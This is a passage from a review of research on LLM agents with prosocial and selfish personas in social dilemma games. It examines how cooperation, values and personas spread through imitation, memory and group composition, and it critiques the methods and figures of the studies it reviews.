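With two scripted contributors in the group, belief error was 0.050 lower and strategic deviation was 0.041 lower. The researchers conclude that the agents became more pessimistic and exploited the scripted players. They argue that contributions rose only because the surroundings had improved, which hid a decline in the agents' own willingness to cooperate.

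But the method produces a negative result almost automatically, because "reality" includes the scripted players. In a group without them, the average contribution and the average of what each agent sees others contribute are the same number, so belief error and strategic deviation add up to zero across the group. Now suppose that there are two scripted players and that the eight agents contribute an average share c. Each agent sees an average of (2 + 7c)/9 from the others, so the two terms must add up to:

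c − (2 + 7c)/9 = −2(1 − c)/9

This is negative unless the agents contribute everything. If they contribute 59%, it is −0.091, which is exactly the sum of the two reported changes. The agents could have produced these figures even if they were just as willing to cooperate as before, or more so. They did give less than they predicted others would give, but so did most of the human conditional cooperators studied by Fischbacher and colleagues.

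In the transfer test after round ten, each agent played a single round with what the prompt described as nine new strangers. It had no record of their contributions, and its only record of its own past was the last summary it had written. The number of scripted contributors it had played with before had no significant effect overall on how much it contributed. Contributions depended much more on the model. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4 of 10 tokens, Gemini contributed more, and GPT-4.1 contributed very little.

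The researchers argue that the agents had complied with a cooperative norm without adopting it as their own. The transfer test is reasonable evidence against a lasting change of values, but it doesn't show that the agents were merely complying. A conditional cooperator would also hold back, because it has no evidence that the strangers will contribute, and a tactical player would hold back because a single round leaves no later behaviour to influence. To tell these two apart, researchers could keep the single round but tell the agent that the strangers usually contribute. Only a conditional cooperator should then contribute again.

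The design also made a lasting effect hard to find. The researchers removed all of the history except one short summary, so any change could carry over only through that summary, whereas a person who moves to a new group remembers the old one.

In one exception, GPT-4.1 agents contributed more to the strangers if they had previously played with two scripted contributors and everyone's contributions had been visible. The estimated interaction effect was 2.14 tokens. The researchers suggest that the model went along with the group while others could see its contributions, then returned to self-interest once they could not. This explanation fits the result poorly, because the agents were still contributing more in the transfer test, after the scrutiny had ended. The finding comes from only six games, so it may be due to chance.

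The agents' written reasoning is weak evidence of whether they kept to their persona. The researchers note that words about cooperation were equally common with and without scripted contributors, and take this as a sign that the agents' moral outlook had not changed. But word counts are a poor guide to behaviour. In the groups run by Jung and colleagues, Llama's use of cooperative words rose from 0.08 to 2.26 per 100 words when two resilient cooperators were present, even though its agents without a persona cooperated less. Some of that increase may have come from the resilient cooperators themselves, whose prompt contains many such words.

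### How values and grievances spread

Reading one another's answers can also influence the values agents express. In *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026), an agent read five others' answers to yes-or-no questions about a particular value, then answered the questions itself. Some of the five were prompted to endorse or reject the value as strongly as possible. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 10. The agent's susceptibility, β, is the slope of its own score against the others' average score. If β is 0.5, a two-point shift in the others' average moves the agent's score by one point.

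Averaged over 56 values, β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. In more detailed tests on Qwen3-8B, prosocial values such as benevolence were the most resistant to influence, but their average β was 0.45, so the agent still followed almost half of any shift in the others. Personas that included an instruction to be open to influence generally raised β.

Small differences in susceptibility matter more when influence passes through several agents. If each layer of agents passes on a fraction β of the shift it receives, β³ of the original shift remains after three layers. That is 94% for a value with a β of 0.98, 21% for 0.59 and 2% for 0.28. Liu and colleagues simulated layers of five agents using values with these three levels of susceptibility, and likewise found that some shifts persisted while others soon faded.

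These results cover what agents say right after reading others' answers. They do not show that an agent would keep the new value once those answers were gone, or act on it when doing so put it at a disadvantage. Agents can also influence each other's strategies instead of their values. For example, imitating higher earners seemed to shorten the survival of the fishing villages simulated by Gupta and colleagues, and copying can replace one persona with another.

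In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how unfair treatment affects prosocial intentions. Their agents had detailed profiles, which included scores for altruism and empathy and stayed the same throughout. The agents rated their willingness to help on a seven-point scale. In one scenario, an agent had volunteered alongside someone else, but only the other person received the promised payment, and willingness to volunteer fell by 25% to 32%. In another, a rule required everyone to donate 1,000 yuan regardless of income, and willingness to donate fell by 19% to 23%.

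The researchers then placed 104 GPT-4o agents in a social network and exposed 20% of them to the unequal burden. In each of 30 rounds, a random tenth of the network's connections became active. By round ten, most agents perceived more unfairness, including many that had not been treated unfairly, and prosocial intentions fell across the network.

Zhou and colleagues wrote part of this contagion into the prompts, although they describe it as spreading through observation and inference. An agent that came into contact with the affected group read that its "close teammates" had refused to donate again after unfair treatment by the organisers. Because the message included both the refusal and the reason for it, the agent had little left to infer. If the agent's prosocial score then fell and its sense of unfairness rose, it joined the group that passed the message on. The procedure, as described,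 has no way for an agent to leave that group and no message about good treatment that could spread in the same way.

In the simulation, GPT-4o lowers its stated willingness to help when it hears that others have been treated badly and have stopped helping. This could be a sensible response to unreliable organisers, with no loss of altruism. If the agents quickly became willing again after learning that the organisers had put things right, that would suggest their reluctance depended on the organisers' behaviour. Continued reluctance would suggest a more lasting change.

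### Agents designed to stay in character

Another approach is to let an agent's orientation change during play but limit how far it can go. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Interest*, built agents of four types: altruistic, prosocial, individualistic and competitive. Each type has an expected range of social value orientation. The agent keeps track of eight desires, such as comfort, and estimates how satisfied it and the others are. It then recalculates its orientation at every step:

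angle = arctan(others' satisfaction / own satisfaction)

If the angle leaves the expected range, the prompt steers the agent back towards that range. The agent also predicts which actions will keep the angle within the range and chooses the one among them that best satisfies its desires.

In the main six-step experiments, all four types stayed within their ranges on average. Lin and colleagues present this as confirmation that the system preserves distinct orientations. The result shows that the correction works, but it does not show whether agents would keep their orientation without it.

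The angle is also a questionable measure of values. Saponara and colleagues used choices about dividing points, which show how much a person is willing to give up for somebody else. Here the angle depends instead on how satisfied everyone is. If both satisfaction scores are 4, the angle is 45 degrees. If bad luck then halves the other person's score, the angle drops to about 27 degrees, although the agent still cares just as much.

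In a simulated school, Lin and colleagues gave every agent in a group the same type, which the software kept fixed. Cooperative acts made up 15% of altruistic agents' actions in a shared dormitory and 56% during a class election. A change in an agent's cooperation rate can therefore come from the situation alone.

### When agents remember past defections

A defection can affect later play only if the agent still has a record of it. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) varied the length of that record in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*. They placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a two-dimensional plane, where they could move around and play the prisoner's dilemma with anyone nearby. Each agent had its own random scores on the Big Five personality traits. The prompt showed each neighbour's current strategy and the results of up to three past interactions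 with that neighbour. The researchers also ran a version without personality scores.

| Past interactions shown for each neighbour | Cooperation with personality scores | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

With no memory, the agents gathered in large cooperative clusters. With one remembered interaction, clusters formed and collapsed repeatedly. With three, the agents that had personality scores moved apart, and almost all of them defected.

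The agents had not lost their personas, though. The prompt repeated the scores at every step, and with one remembered interaction, when average cooperation was already down to 26%, more agreeable agents still cooperated more (a correlation of 0.55). A population can therefore mostly stop cooperating while its members still differ in the ways their personas suggest.

Hishiki and colleagues think that agents with low agreeableness or high neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety) start the distrust, and that memory then keeps it going. They found that the agents' sentences about the past became more negative as memory grew longer, even in the first 30 steps, and they interpret this as an intrinsic tendency of the model. But on average half the agents started as defectors, and the simulation reversed 3% of choices at random, so a longer memory also contained more bad experiences to write about.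 Giving agents identical invented histories would separate the model's tendency from the effect of the agents' experiences.

Glynatsi and colleagues prove that cooperation can last even when players respond to several past rounds, provided their strategies make cooperation the other player's best reply. The agents here could retaliate or move away, but nothing ensured that they would forgive at the right moment.

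The comparison with agents that had no personality scores also leaves the cause partly unclear, because removing the scores removed both the differences between agents and any mention of personality. Mentioning neuroticism may itself make a model act more warily. A further version in which every agent had the same average scores would show whether the differences or the mention of personality made cooperation so fragile.

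## Which personas spread when success is copied

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the composition and kept it fixed. But if users can see how well other people's assistants are doing, they may switch to whichever instruction earns more, which changes the composition without anyone planning it. Researchers model this switching as payoff-biased imitation. Such copying can drive out prosocial personas even when everyone would be better off keeping them, but it does not always do so.

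### The copying rule

Willis and colleagues use the Fermi rule. User i compares payoffs with a randomly chosen user j, then copies j's choice of model and persona with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the two users' payoffs and β sets how much payoffs matter. When β is 0, the decision is a coin toss. When β is very large, users almost always copy anyone who earned more and almost never copy anyone who earned less.

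Willis and colleagues set β to 1 and rescale payoffs so that 0 is the least a single agent could earn and 1 is the most. Take a group of four in their public goods game, where one agent contributes in all 20 rounds and another never does. The defector earns 20 units more. An agent's total for the game can be anything from 10 to 50 units, so the rescaled gap is 20/40 = 0.5. The contributor's user copies the defector's user with probability

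1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.62

and copying in the other direction has a probability of 0.38. Even the largest possible gap gives a probability of only 0.73, so users in this model often copy someone who is doing worse. A small advantage can still decide the outcome if it persists for many generations.

The effect of a given β depends on the payoff scale. Huynh and colleagues also set β to 1 in their study of the collective-risk dilemma, but they measure payoffs in the game's own units, and a player can keep up to 40. On that scale, a payoff gap of 5 units makes copying 99% likely.

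### Why defectors gain, and when cooperators can do better

A defector in the public goods game always earns exactly 1 more per round than a contributor beside it, because it also keeps its own unit. In a group of four with a multiplier of 2, the payoffs are:

| Contributors in the group | Each contributor earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
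| 0 | – | 1 |

Users compare themselves with people in other groups as well as their own, so they can see a contributor doing better than a defector. This never happens within a group, but a contributor among contributors earns more than a defector among defectors. If eight contributors and eight defectors form four groups, with four, three, one and zero contributors, the contributors earn 1.625 on average and the defectors 1.375, even though the defectors earn more in both of the mixed groups. Biologists call this kind of effect group selection. A trait that does worse within every mixed group can still spread if groups with more of it do much better.

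Random grouping rarely sorts players this well. When half of a large population contributes, a group of four has a one in 16 chance of consisting entirely of contributors, while a group of 64 has a chance of about one in 18 billion billion. Even in groups of four, if players always make the same move, chance does not put contributors together often enough for them to out-earn defectors. Contributors earn 1.25 on average and defectors earn 1.75.

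Conditional cooperation can reverse this result. Suppose that prosocial agents contribute in the first of 20 rounds and then continue only if enough of the other three also contributed, while selfish agents always defect. With random groups of four, the payoffs above imply the following:

| Other contributors that a prosocial agent needs | Prosocial agents earn more on average when their share of the population is |
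|---|---|
| 3 | above 30% |
| 2 | between 15% and 72% |
| 1 or 0 | never |

Strict cooperators lose a little in the first round of a mixed group and then stop cooperating, so defectors gain almost nothing from them, while all-prosocial groups earn twice as much throughout the game. Agents that need only two others to cooperate keep cooperating despite a single defector. Selfish agents therefore gain ground when prosocial agents make up more than 72% of the population and lose ground below that, so the two types can coexist. Agents more forgiving than these always lose out.

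Group size strongly affects which personas spread. If prosocial agents in groups of 64 need all 63 others to contribute, they earn more on average only when they make up at least 95% of the population. One more prosocial agent often decides whether cooperation continues in a smaller group but seldom does in a group of 64, so users have more reason to keep the persona when groups are small.

### Copying over 2,000 generations

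Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of three models and either a prosocial or a selfish persona. In every generation, the simulation formed random groups until each user's agent had played at least four games. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user and used the Fermi rule to decide whether to switch to that user's model and persona. Users could see each other's models, personas and payoffs, but not the strategies the models had written. A user who switched received a new strategy of the chosen type. Each user also had a 0.25% chance of switching persona at random and the same chance of switching model.

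The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run. These are the averages over the last 100 generations:

| Game | Group size | Prosocial users | Welfare efficiency | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Collective-risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
| Common-pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, prosocial (43%) |
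| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Collective-risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
| Common-pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

If payoffs made no difference, random switching would keep the prosocial share at about 50%. Copying therefore reduced the share in five of the six cases, most of all in large groups. In the collective-risk dilemma, a 64-player group in which nobody ever contributes scores 24% efficiency, so the groups that scored 23% almost never averted the disaster.

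The one case above 50% mainly reflects Gemini's success rather than that of the prosocial persona. In the common-pool game with groups of four, 43% of users had a prosocial Gemini agent and 41% had a selfish one. Gemini does well in small groups in this game whatever the mix of personas, so users who copied high earners mostly ended up with Gemini, and the agent's persona mattered little.

The collective-risk dilemma favours selfish personas for a different reason. Prosocial agents contribute more than the group needs, so an agent that contributes less usually earns an extra unit without putting the threshold at risk. Users keep switching to selfish agents until the surplus is gone. In groups of four, welfare holds up fairly well with only 18% prosocial users, because some selfish agents also contribute.

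Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. They suggest that some groups will be entirely prosocial by chance and earn enough to make up for losses elsewhere. They expected more games per generation to weaken this effect, because each agent's good and bad luck would average out. But raising the minimum from four games to 16 changed the prosocial shares by no more than 2 percentage points. The success of prosocial personas therefore does not seem to depend on their users getting lucky in a generation. Conditional cooperation is a better explanation, because it can raise prosocial agents' average payoff even when they play in many randomly formed groups.

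Changing the selection strength, β, had more effect. A higher β generally lowered the prosocial share but did not always lower welfare. In the common-pool game with groups of four, it raised efficiency because users switched to Gemini more consistently.

### When the whole population is one group

Population size matters as well as group size. Huynh and colleagues studied this in their collective-risk dilemma, using five models without personas as the competing types. They measured what each model earned in every mix of two models, then calculated which model would spread under the Fermi rule if new types arrived only rarely. Groups always had six players, and the population was either a single group or 30 players who met in random groups.

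In the population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute slightly less than its share. Everyone in a group faces the same risk of disaster, so whoever contributes less expects to keep more, unless disaster is certain. For example, a group of five Gemini players and one Qwen player narrowly misses its target. Each Gemini player has 20 units left and the Qwen player has 22, but there is a 90% chance that they lose everything. On average, each Gemini player would keep 2 units and the Qwen player 2.2, whereas players in a group of six Gemini players would have kept 20 each. Qwen's shortfall reduces its own expected payoff by almost 18 units, but selection still favours it because a population of six contains only this one group, and the Gemini players in it do slightly worse.

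The population of 30 included other groups for comparison, some of which reached the target. Selection then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its share, when the probability of disaster was 50% or 90%. This change occurred with as few as seven or eight players. At a probability of 10%, Qwen won in both populations because missing the target carried little risk.

At the 90% risk level, copying the most successful player in the population of six led to groups that reached the target in 47% of games. Picking a model at random would have led to groups that reached it in 76%.

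This finding is consistent with that of Willis and colleagues, whose larger groups did worse. In both studies, restraint did better when each group was a small part of the population. Willis and colleagues varied group size in a population of 512, while Huynh and colleagues varied population size and kept groups at six. Huynh and colleagues also report that the winning models could change when they removed one of the five models from the competition or made selection weak.

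### Copying successful groups

Users could also copy from the most successful group instead of the most successful individual. If one group of four has three contributors and another has none, the highest earner is the lone defector in the first group, with 2.5 units, so anyone who copies the best individual becomes a defector. But the first group also has the higher average, 1.75 units compared with 1, so someone who copies a random member of the most successful group has a three-in-four chance of becoming a contributor.

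Huynh and colleagues cite *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026), which compared individual and group selection on agents' prompts. Under individual selection, the prompts evolved until the agents defected, while group selection kept the prompts prosocial.

Language models might not copy groups when given the choice. *When groups attract* (2026) asked models from six families, including Claude, Gemini and GPT, which imitation rule they preferred. They slightly preferred copying successful individuals to copying successful groups, but favoured a rule that used both kinds of information. Their choice of rule was also related to how they played. Models told they had an individual-oriented identity were the least likely to contribute in a public goods game.

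### Aggressive and cooperative agents in pairs

When successful agents are copied, cooperation survives much more easily in a repeated two-player game, where an agent can retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else. In 2025, Willis and colleagues studied a population of 12 agents with aggressive, cooperative or neutral instructions. The aggressive instruction is the closest to a selfish persona, although it specifies a style of play rather than the goal of getting the highest payoff. Every pair played 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The simulation then copied one agent, favoring those with higher payoffs, and the copy replaced an agent picked at random. This procedure, called a Moran process, continued until all 12 agents were the same type.

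With ChatGPT-4o and the basic prompt, aggressive agents earned an average of 2.09 points a round against cooperative agents, which earned 1.55. But cooperative agents earned 3.00 each when paired with each other, while aggressive agents earned 1.81. Which type earns more overall therefore depends on how often each type meets each kind of partner. The middle columns below are calculated from the reported payoffs for each pairing, and the last column gives the share of 100 runs in which the aggressive type took over.

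| Starting population (aggressive, cooperative, neutral) | Average payoff, aggressive | Average payoff, cooperative | Aggressive takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.08 | 2.47 | 14% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 66% |

If payoffs had no effect, each type's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, which is 33% for aggressive agents in the first row and 67% in the second. The results fit the payoffs very well. Aggressive agents took over much less often than that when they started with a third of the population, and almost exactly that often when they started with two thirds and both types earned the same. A larger aggressive majority would have had an advantage.

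With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the aggressive type took over in only 4% and 36% of runs. The model's aggressive strategies provoked so much retaliation that they earned just 1.42 against cooperative agents. When the simulation reversed 10% of moves at random, the aggressive type generally took over more often. Willis and colleagues suggest that accidental defections make deliberate ones harder to recognise and punish.

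*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. Each model wrote strategies under three kinds of prompt, which gave 12 combinations of model and prompt. When the types started in equal numbers and there were no random errors, the cooperative type took over most often in ten combinations and the neutral type in the other two. But when the aggressive type started as the majority and there were random errors, it took over in 52% to 77% of runs.

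Cooperation can survive an aggressive takeover. In runs without errors that started from an aggressive majority, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive type took over 12% of the time under the basic prompt, but 59% of the time when the model first criticised and rewrote its own strategies. With the rewritten strategies, two aggressive agents earned 2.43 points a round when they met, compared with 1.00 under the basic prompt. The aggressive instruction spread more easily partly because agents that followed it had become more cooperative.

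Zúñiga Bolívar notes that these results are in tension with the selfish outcomes in the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, and leaves open whether the copying procedure or the population size explains the difference. The game itself probably explains much of it, because an agent in a large anonymous group cannot single out one defector for retaliation.

### Punishment can change the winner

Direct punishment is another way to target defectors in a group. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* tested it in the Diner's Dilemma, in which diners who will split the bill equally each choose a budget or a premium meal. Ordering the premium meal is defection because the others pay most of the extra cost.

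Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate in two groups of four. Their prompts gave them one of four strategies:

- A Reluctant Cooperator defects until someone punishes it, then cooperates from then on.
- An Easy Going Cooperator always cooperates and never punishes.
- A Cooperator-Punisher cooperates and punishes defectors.
- A Moralist cooperates and punishes both defectors and those who fail to punish.

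After each meal, agents could switch strategies under the Fermi rule. One starting population had two Reluctant Cooperators among its eight agents, and the other had three. For each population, the researchers either left the cost of punishment up to the model or set it at 1 for the punisher and 3 or 6 for the punished agent.

When the model judged the size of the penalties itself, Reluctant Cooperators came to dominate both populations, one of them by the second meal. The researchers infer that the model's penalties were too small to cancel the gain from defecting. With either fixed penalty, Reluctant Cooperators lost ground to Moralists and Cooperator-Punishers. The same set of personas can therefore have different winners, depending on how much a defector loses when others punish it.

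Punishing others lowers an agent's own payoff, so an Easy Going Cooperator has an advantage over agents that punish. Moralists remove this advantage by punishing agents that leave punishment to others.

The contest between Moralists and Cooperator-Punishers is much harder to interpret. With the first starting population, the two coexisted at the lower penalty and Moralists took over at the higher one. With the second population, these outcomes were reversed. Once nobody defects or fails to punish, the two strategies lead to the same behaviour and the same payoff, so which one gets copied is random, and in a population of eight either can easily disappear. The study consists of one ten-meal simulation for each of six conditions, and the researchers call its results preliminary.

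### Personas that change as they spread

In the studies above, users or agents choose from a fixed list of instructions. A persona could also change slightly each time someone copies it. *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2024) simulated this with 30 agents, each with a persona of about ten words. Llama 2 read each persona and chose a move in the prisoner's dilemma for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. Agents that earned more had more descendants. The model rephrased each descendant's persona with a probability of 5%, making it more cooperative or more selfish at random.

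Over 15 runs of 1,000 generations, agents cooperated 31% of the time on average, but the rate swung widely. In one run, cooperation stayed near 5% until about generation 300, when the dominant persona's description began with "Pursues personal gain consistently". It reached about 75% around generation 850, with personas that valued teamwork and shared success, then fell to 15% within 50 generations, after a persona that put personal success first had spread. Stopping this run at generation 850 instead of 900 would have led to the opposite conclusion. A ten-meal simulation is far too short to show whether its winning persona would last.

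*Dynamic Personality in LLM Agents* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also models personalities that evolve in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the same game with neighbours in a network, and their prompts evolved over 100 generations in English, French and Hindi. Cooperation persisted in every language and network, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure. This may be because some networks, unlike random grouping, keep cooperative agents next to one another.

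When a language model rewrites the instructions, the population can change even if success doesn't affect which instructions survive. If a model made personas a little kinder each time it rephrased them, cooperation would rise without any selection for it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem for a 2024 donation-game experiment, in which the better-performing half of the agents survived each generation and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. Selection could have caused these trends, but so could each model's habits when writing new strategies. The market study therefore includes a neutral condition, in which prompts change but success does not affect which ones survive. The simulation by Willis and colleagues avoids the problem because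 random switches between its two personas are equally likely in both directions.

### Users who care about more than payoff

People do not choose an assistant only by how much it earns them. They may, for example, prefer one that treats others fairly. Willis and colleagues say that their model leaves out every preference unrelated to payoff, along with brand loyalty and switching costs. They present their results as indications of risks and differences between models, not as predictions, and make no claim about how quickly a real population would change.

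These omissions matter in different ways. If switching costs made users equally slow to adopt either persona, copying would take longer but still favour the same one. Brand loyalty discourages users from changing models more than from changing personas, because they can replace "prosocial" with "selfish" without leaving the company. Brand loyalty would therefore undermine Gemini's success in the common-pool game more than it would limit the spread of selfish personas in large groups.

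A preference for prosocial assistants is a more serious challenge to the model, and the results allow a rough estimate of how strong it would have to be to cancel the advantage of selfish users. In the public goods game with groups of 64, random switching pulls the prosocial share back towards 50% while copying pulls it down, and the two balance at 11%. With a switching rate of 0.25%, the Fermi rule implies that selfish users are ahead at that point by only about 0.04 on the payoff scale from 0 to 1, so a preference worth that much to users would be enough.

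However, selfish agents have only a small advantage at that point, because hardly anyone is contributing and there is little to exploit. If more prosocial agents joined and kept contributing whatever the others did, each would fall behind the defectors in its group by 0.34. A mild preference for prosocial personas could stop them from declining further, but restoring cooperation in large groups would probably take a much stronger preference, or some way to reward contributors and penalise defectors.

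## Whether a variety of personas helps the group

Replacing a selfish agent with a prosocial one raises the group's average prosociality and also changes its mix of personas, so either change could explain an increase in the group's earnings. A fair test of variety keeps the share of selfish agents in the whole population fixed and changes only how the agents are grouped.

### The same agents, sorted or mixed

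Take 20 agents, ten prosocial and ten selfish, who play in two groups of ten. Sorting puts all the prosocial agents in one group and all the selfish ones in the other. Mixing puts five of each in both groups. With the payoffs and response rules used earlier, the average welfare efficiency of the two groups is:

| Game and players | Sorted | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, everyone follows a fixed move | 0.50 | 0.50 |
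| Public goods, prosocial agents need five other contributors | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| Public goods, GPT's two typical programs | 0.50 | 0.925 |
| Collective-risk, everyone follows a fixed move | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Common-pool, everyone follows a fixed move | 0.48 | 0.14 |

When agents' moves are fixed in the public goods game, grouping makes no difference, because a contribution adds the same amount in any group. Conditional cooperators do much better when sorted, because a mixed group of ten has only five of them, one fewer than they need. In the collective-risk dilemma, the sorted prosocial group contributes twice as much as it has to while the selfish group suffers the disaster, and mixing them prevents both problems. Sorting does better in the common-pool game, because one healthy stock and one ruined stock are worth more together than two declining ones.

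For all five rows, mixing personas gives better results than sorting them into separate groups if a half-and-half group scores above the midpoint between an all-prosocial group and an all-selfish one, and worse results if it scores below. Variety therefore helps when a task needs some members to contribute and others to hold back, and hurts when the task needs a minimum number of cooperators that a mixed group doesn't reach.

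The result can depend on where a single agent is placed. If one prosocial agent swaps places with a selfish one in the other group, the mixed groups have six and four prosocial agents instead of five each. In the public goods game with conditional cooperators, average efficiency then rises from 0.025 to 0.31, because one group now sustains cooperation. In the collective-risk dilemma, it falls from 1.00 to 0.47, as it does with any uneven split, because only one group still reaches the threshold. If agents are assigned to groups at random, the split is even only 34% of the time, and the expected efficiency is about 0.65 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.22 in the public goods game.

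Whether mixing helps also depends on the overall share of selfish agents. When half the population is prosocial, GPT's typical programs do better in mixed groups than in sorted ones, because the selfish program contributes once enough others do. When only 40% is prosocial, mixed groups of ten score 0.02, while sorted groups of the same agents score 0.40.

Willis and colleagues varied the composition of groups, and their results for the collective-risk dilemma agree with the table. All three models did best when about half the group was prosocial. Mixed groups also lasted longest in the rich version of Gupta and colleagues' fishery, but this was consistent only with rule-based agents.

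### Sorting people by how much they contribute

Gächter and Thöni (2005) ran this comparison with people in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*. Students first played a single public goods game in groups of three. Each had 20 tokens, and each token contributed paid 0.6 tokens to every member. The experimenters then ranked the students by how much they had contributed and grouped them in threes from the top down. The students learned how the sorting worked and what their new partners had contributed, then played ten more rounds. Other students played in random groups.

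The table shows average contributions out of 20. The two approximate figures follow from the other averages.

| Groups | Sorted | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Most cooperative third | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Least cooperative third | about 8 | about 5 |
| All groups | 13.9 | 9.5 |

In this game, welfare efficiency equals the average contribution divided by 20, so sorting raised it from 0.48 to 0.70. The comparison is especially demanding for the cooperative groups, because the experimenters classified the sorted groups in advance, by what their members had given in the first game, but picked the top random groups afterwards for having contributed most. For the least cooperative third, the same procedure makes the sorted groups look better than they otherwise would.

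Even so, the sorted free-riders, who had given an average of 0.8 tokens in the first game, surprisingly kept contributing until near the end of the second and stopped only in the last round. Gächter and Thöni suggest that they saw nobody to exploit and realised that they could earn more only by cooperating with one another. Alternatively, each may have hoped that the others were conditional cooperators who had merely been pessimistic. The worked example leaves out this possibility because its selfish agents never contribute.

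Mixing looks better when players can punish. In a version where they could pay to fine one another, the least cooperative third of the random groups gave 14.1 tokens, while sorted groups of free-riders gave 8.8. The most cooperative sorted groups rarely used fines and gave about the same amount without them.

Another experiment found the same average contributions in sorted and random groups. Junikka, Molleman and colleagues (2017), in *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success*, ranked 240 people by their average contribution over ten rounds with changing partners, then had them play 15 rounds in fixed groups of four. Sorting widened the gap between cooperative people, who tended to give more, and uncooperative people, who tended to give less. Telling people about the sorting made no detectable difference.

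The way the experimenters identified types may explain the disagreement. Over ten rounds, a conditional cooperator who keeps meeting free-riders gives less and less, and can end up with a low rank. A single game is too short for this decline to happen. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2019) surveyed 62 papers in *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* and likewise concluded that one-shot games separate cooperative people from free-riders better than repeated games do. Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and colleagues (2004) argue in *Disposition, History and Contributions in Public Goods Experiments* that a person's first contribution reveals their disposition. They found that cooperators invested more when the experiment grouped people by their contributions than when it regrouped them at random.

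Junikka and colleagues found that people who had been more cooperative in the first stage earned more in the second, but only in sorted groups. Sorting could therefore also help prosocial personas spread when users copy high earners.

Such an arrangement may not last if players can move. Guido and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which cooperative people left to found new groups and free-riders followed them. Requiring members to give up money can keep free-riders out. In another experiment in the survey, players chose between groups whose members kept a bonus and groups whose bonus went to the Red Cross. More cooperative players tended to choose the charitable groups, where contributions stayed high. Guido and colleagues also warn that separation is sometimes wasteful. In one game, everybody would have earned most in a single large group, but the players who valued the public good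 most still moved away from the others.

### Sixteen personalities in pairs

Experiments with language models have varied personas much more widely. *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) used the 16 types of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that classifies people by four either-or preferences. Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma ten times for each possible pairing of types.

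The preference that mattered was between "thinking" types, which favour logic and objective criteria, and "feeling" types, which give more weight to people's feelings. These correspond only loosely to selfish and prosocial personas. The thinking prompts include traits such as efficiency and independence, but contain no instruction for the agent to put its own payoff first. Several feeling prompts include the line "Value harmony and cooperation", which comes close to naming the cooperative move.

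| Preference | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| Thinking / feeling | 22% / 76% |
| Extraverted / introverted | 46% / 52% |
| Sensing / intuitive | 50% / 49% |
| Judging / perceiving | 49% / 49% |

The eight feeling types were the eight most cooperative, and the other three preferences made little or no difference, so the 16 personas amounted to roughly two, one feeling and one thinking. A population with all 16 might therefore play much like one with only those two, despite looking far more varied.

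Thinking types earned an average of 45.5 points a game, against 41.2 for feeling types, partly by exploiting them. This exploitation makes total payoffs a misleading test of variety. In this game, a pair earns 6 points a round if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 5 if only one defects, all of which go to the defector. If two agents always cooperate and two always defect, pairing like with like earns 8 points a round in total, while mixed pairs earn 10. Mixing raises the total by a quarter, but each cooperator drops from 3 points to nothing. A study that reported only the total would show a benefit from variety and omit the cooperators' loss.

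### Where the personalities sit in a network

Qiu then placed 50 agents of random types in networks where each agent played separately with each of its neighbours, about four on average. The prompt gave the agent's type, the neighbour's type, their past moves, and the share of all the agent's neighbours that had cooperated in the last round. The cooperation rate reported for networks counts only games in which both players cooperated, so it is stricter than the rate for pairs.

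In the main set-up, this rate was 48% in a regular network, where every agent had exactly four neighbours, and 37% in a "small-world" network with many random shortcuts. Qiu argues that shortcuts let defection reach cooperative clusters that a regular network protects. The regular network did best in all three random set-ups, but this explanation does not fit the clustering figures Qiu reports. Clustering measures how often an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, and the regular network had the lowest of the four networks tested, at 0.09. The set-up also made a larger difference than the type of network, with rates in the regular network ranging from 48% to 65% across set-ups.

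Qiu tested the influence of position by giving the same personality type to the five best-connected agents in a network with a few hubs, or highly connected agents. ESFJ is a feeling type, and ENTJ is a thinking type.

| Type of the five hubs | Set-up 1 | Set-up 2 | Set-up 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
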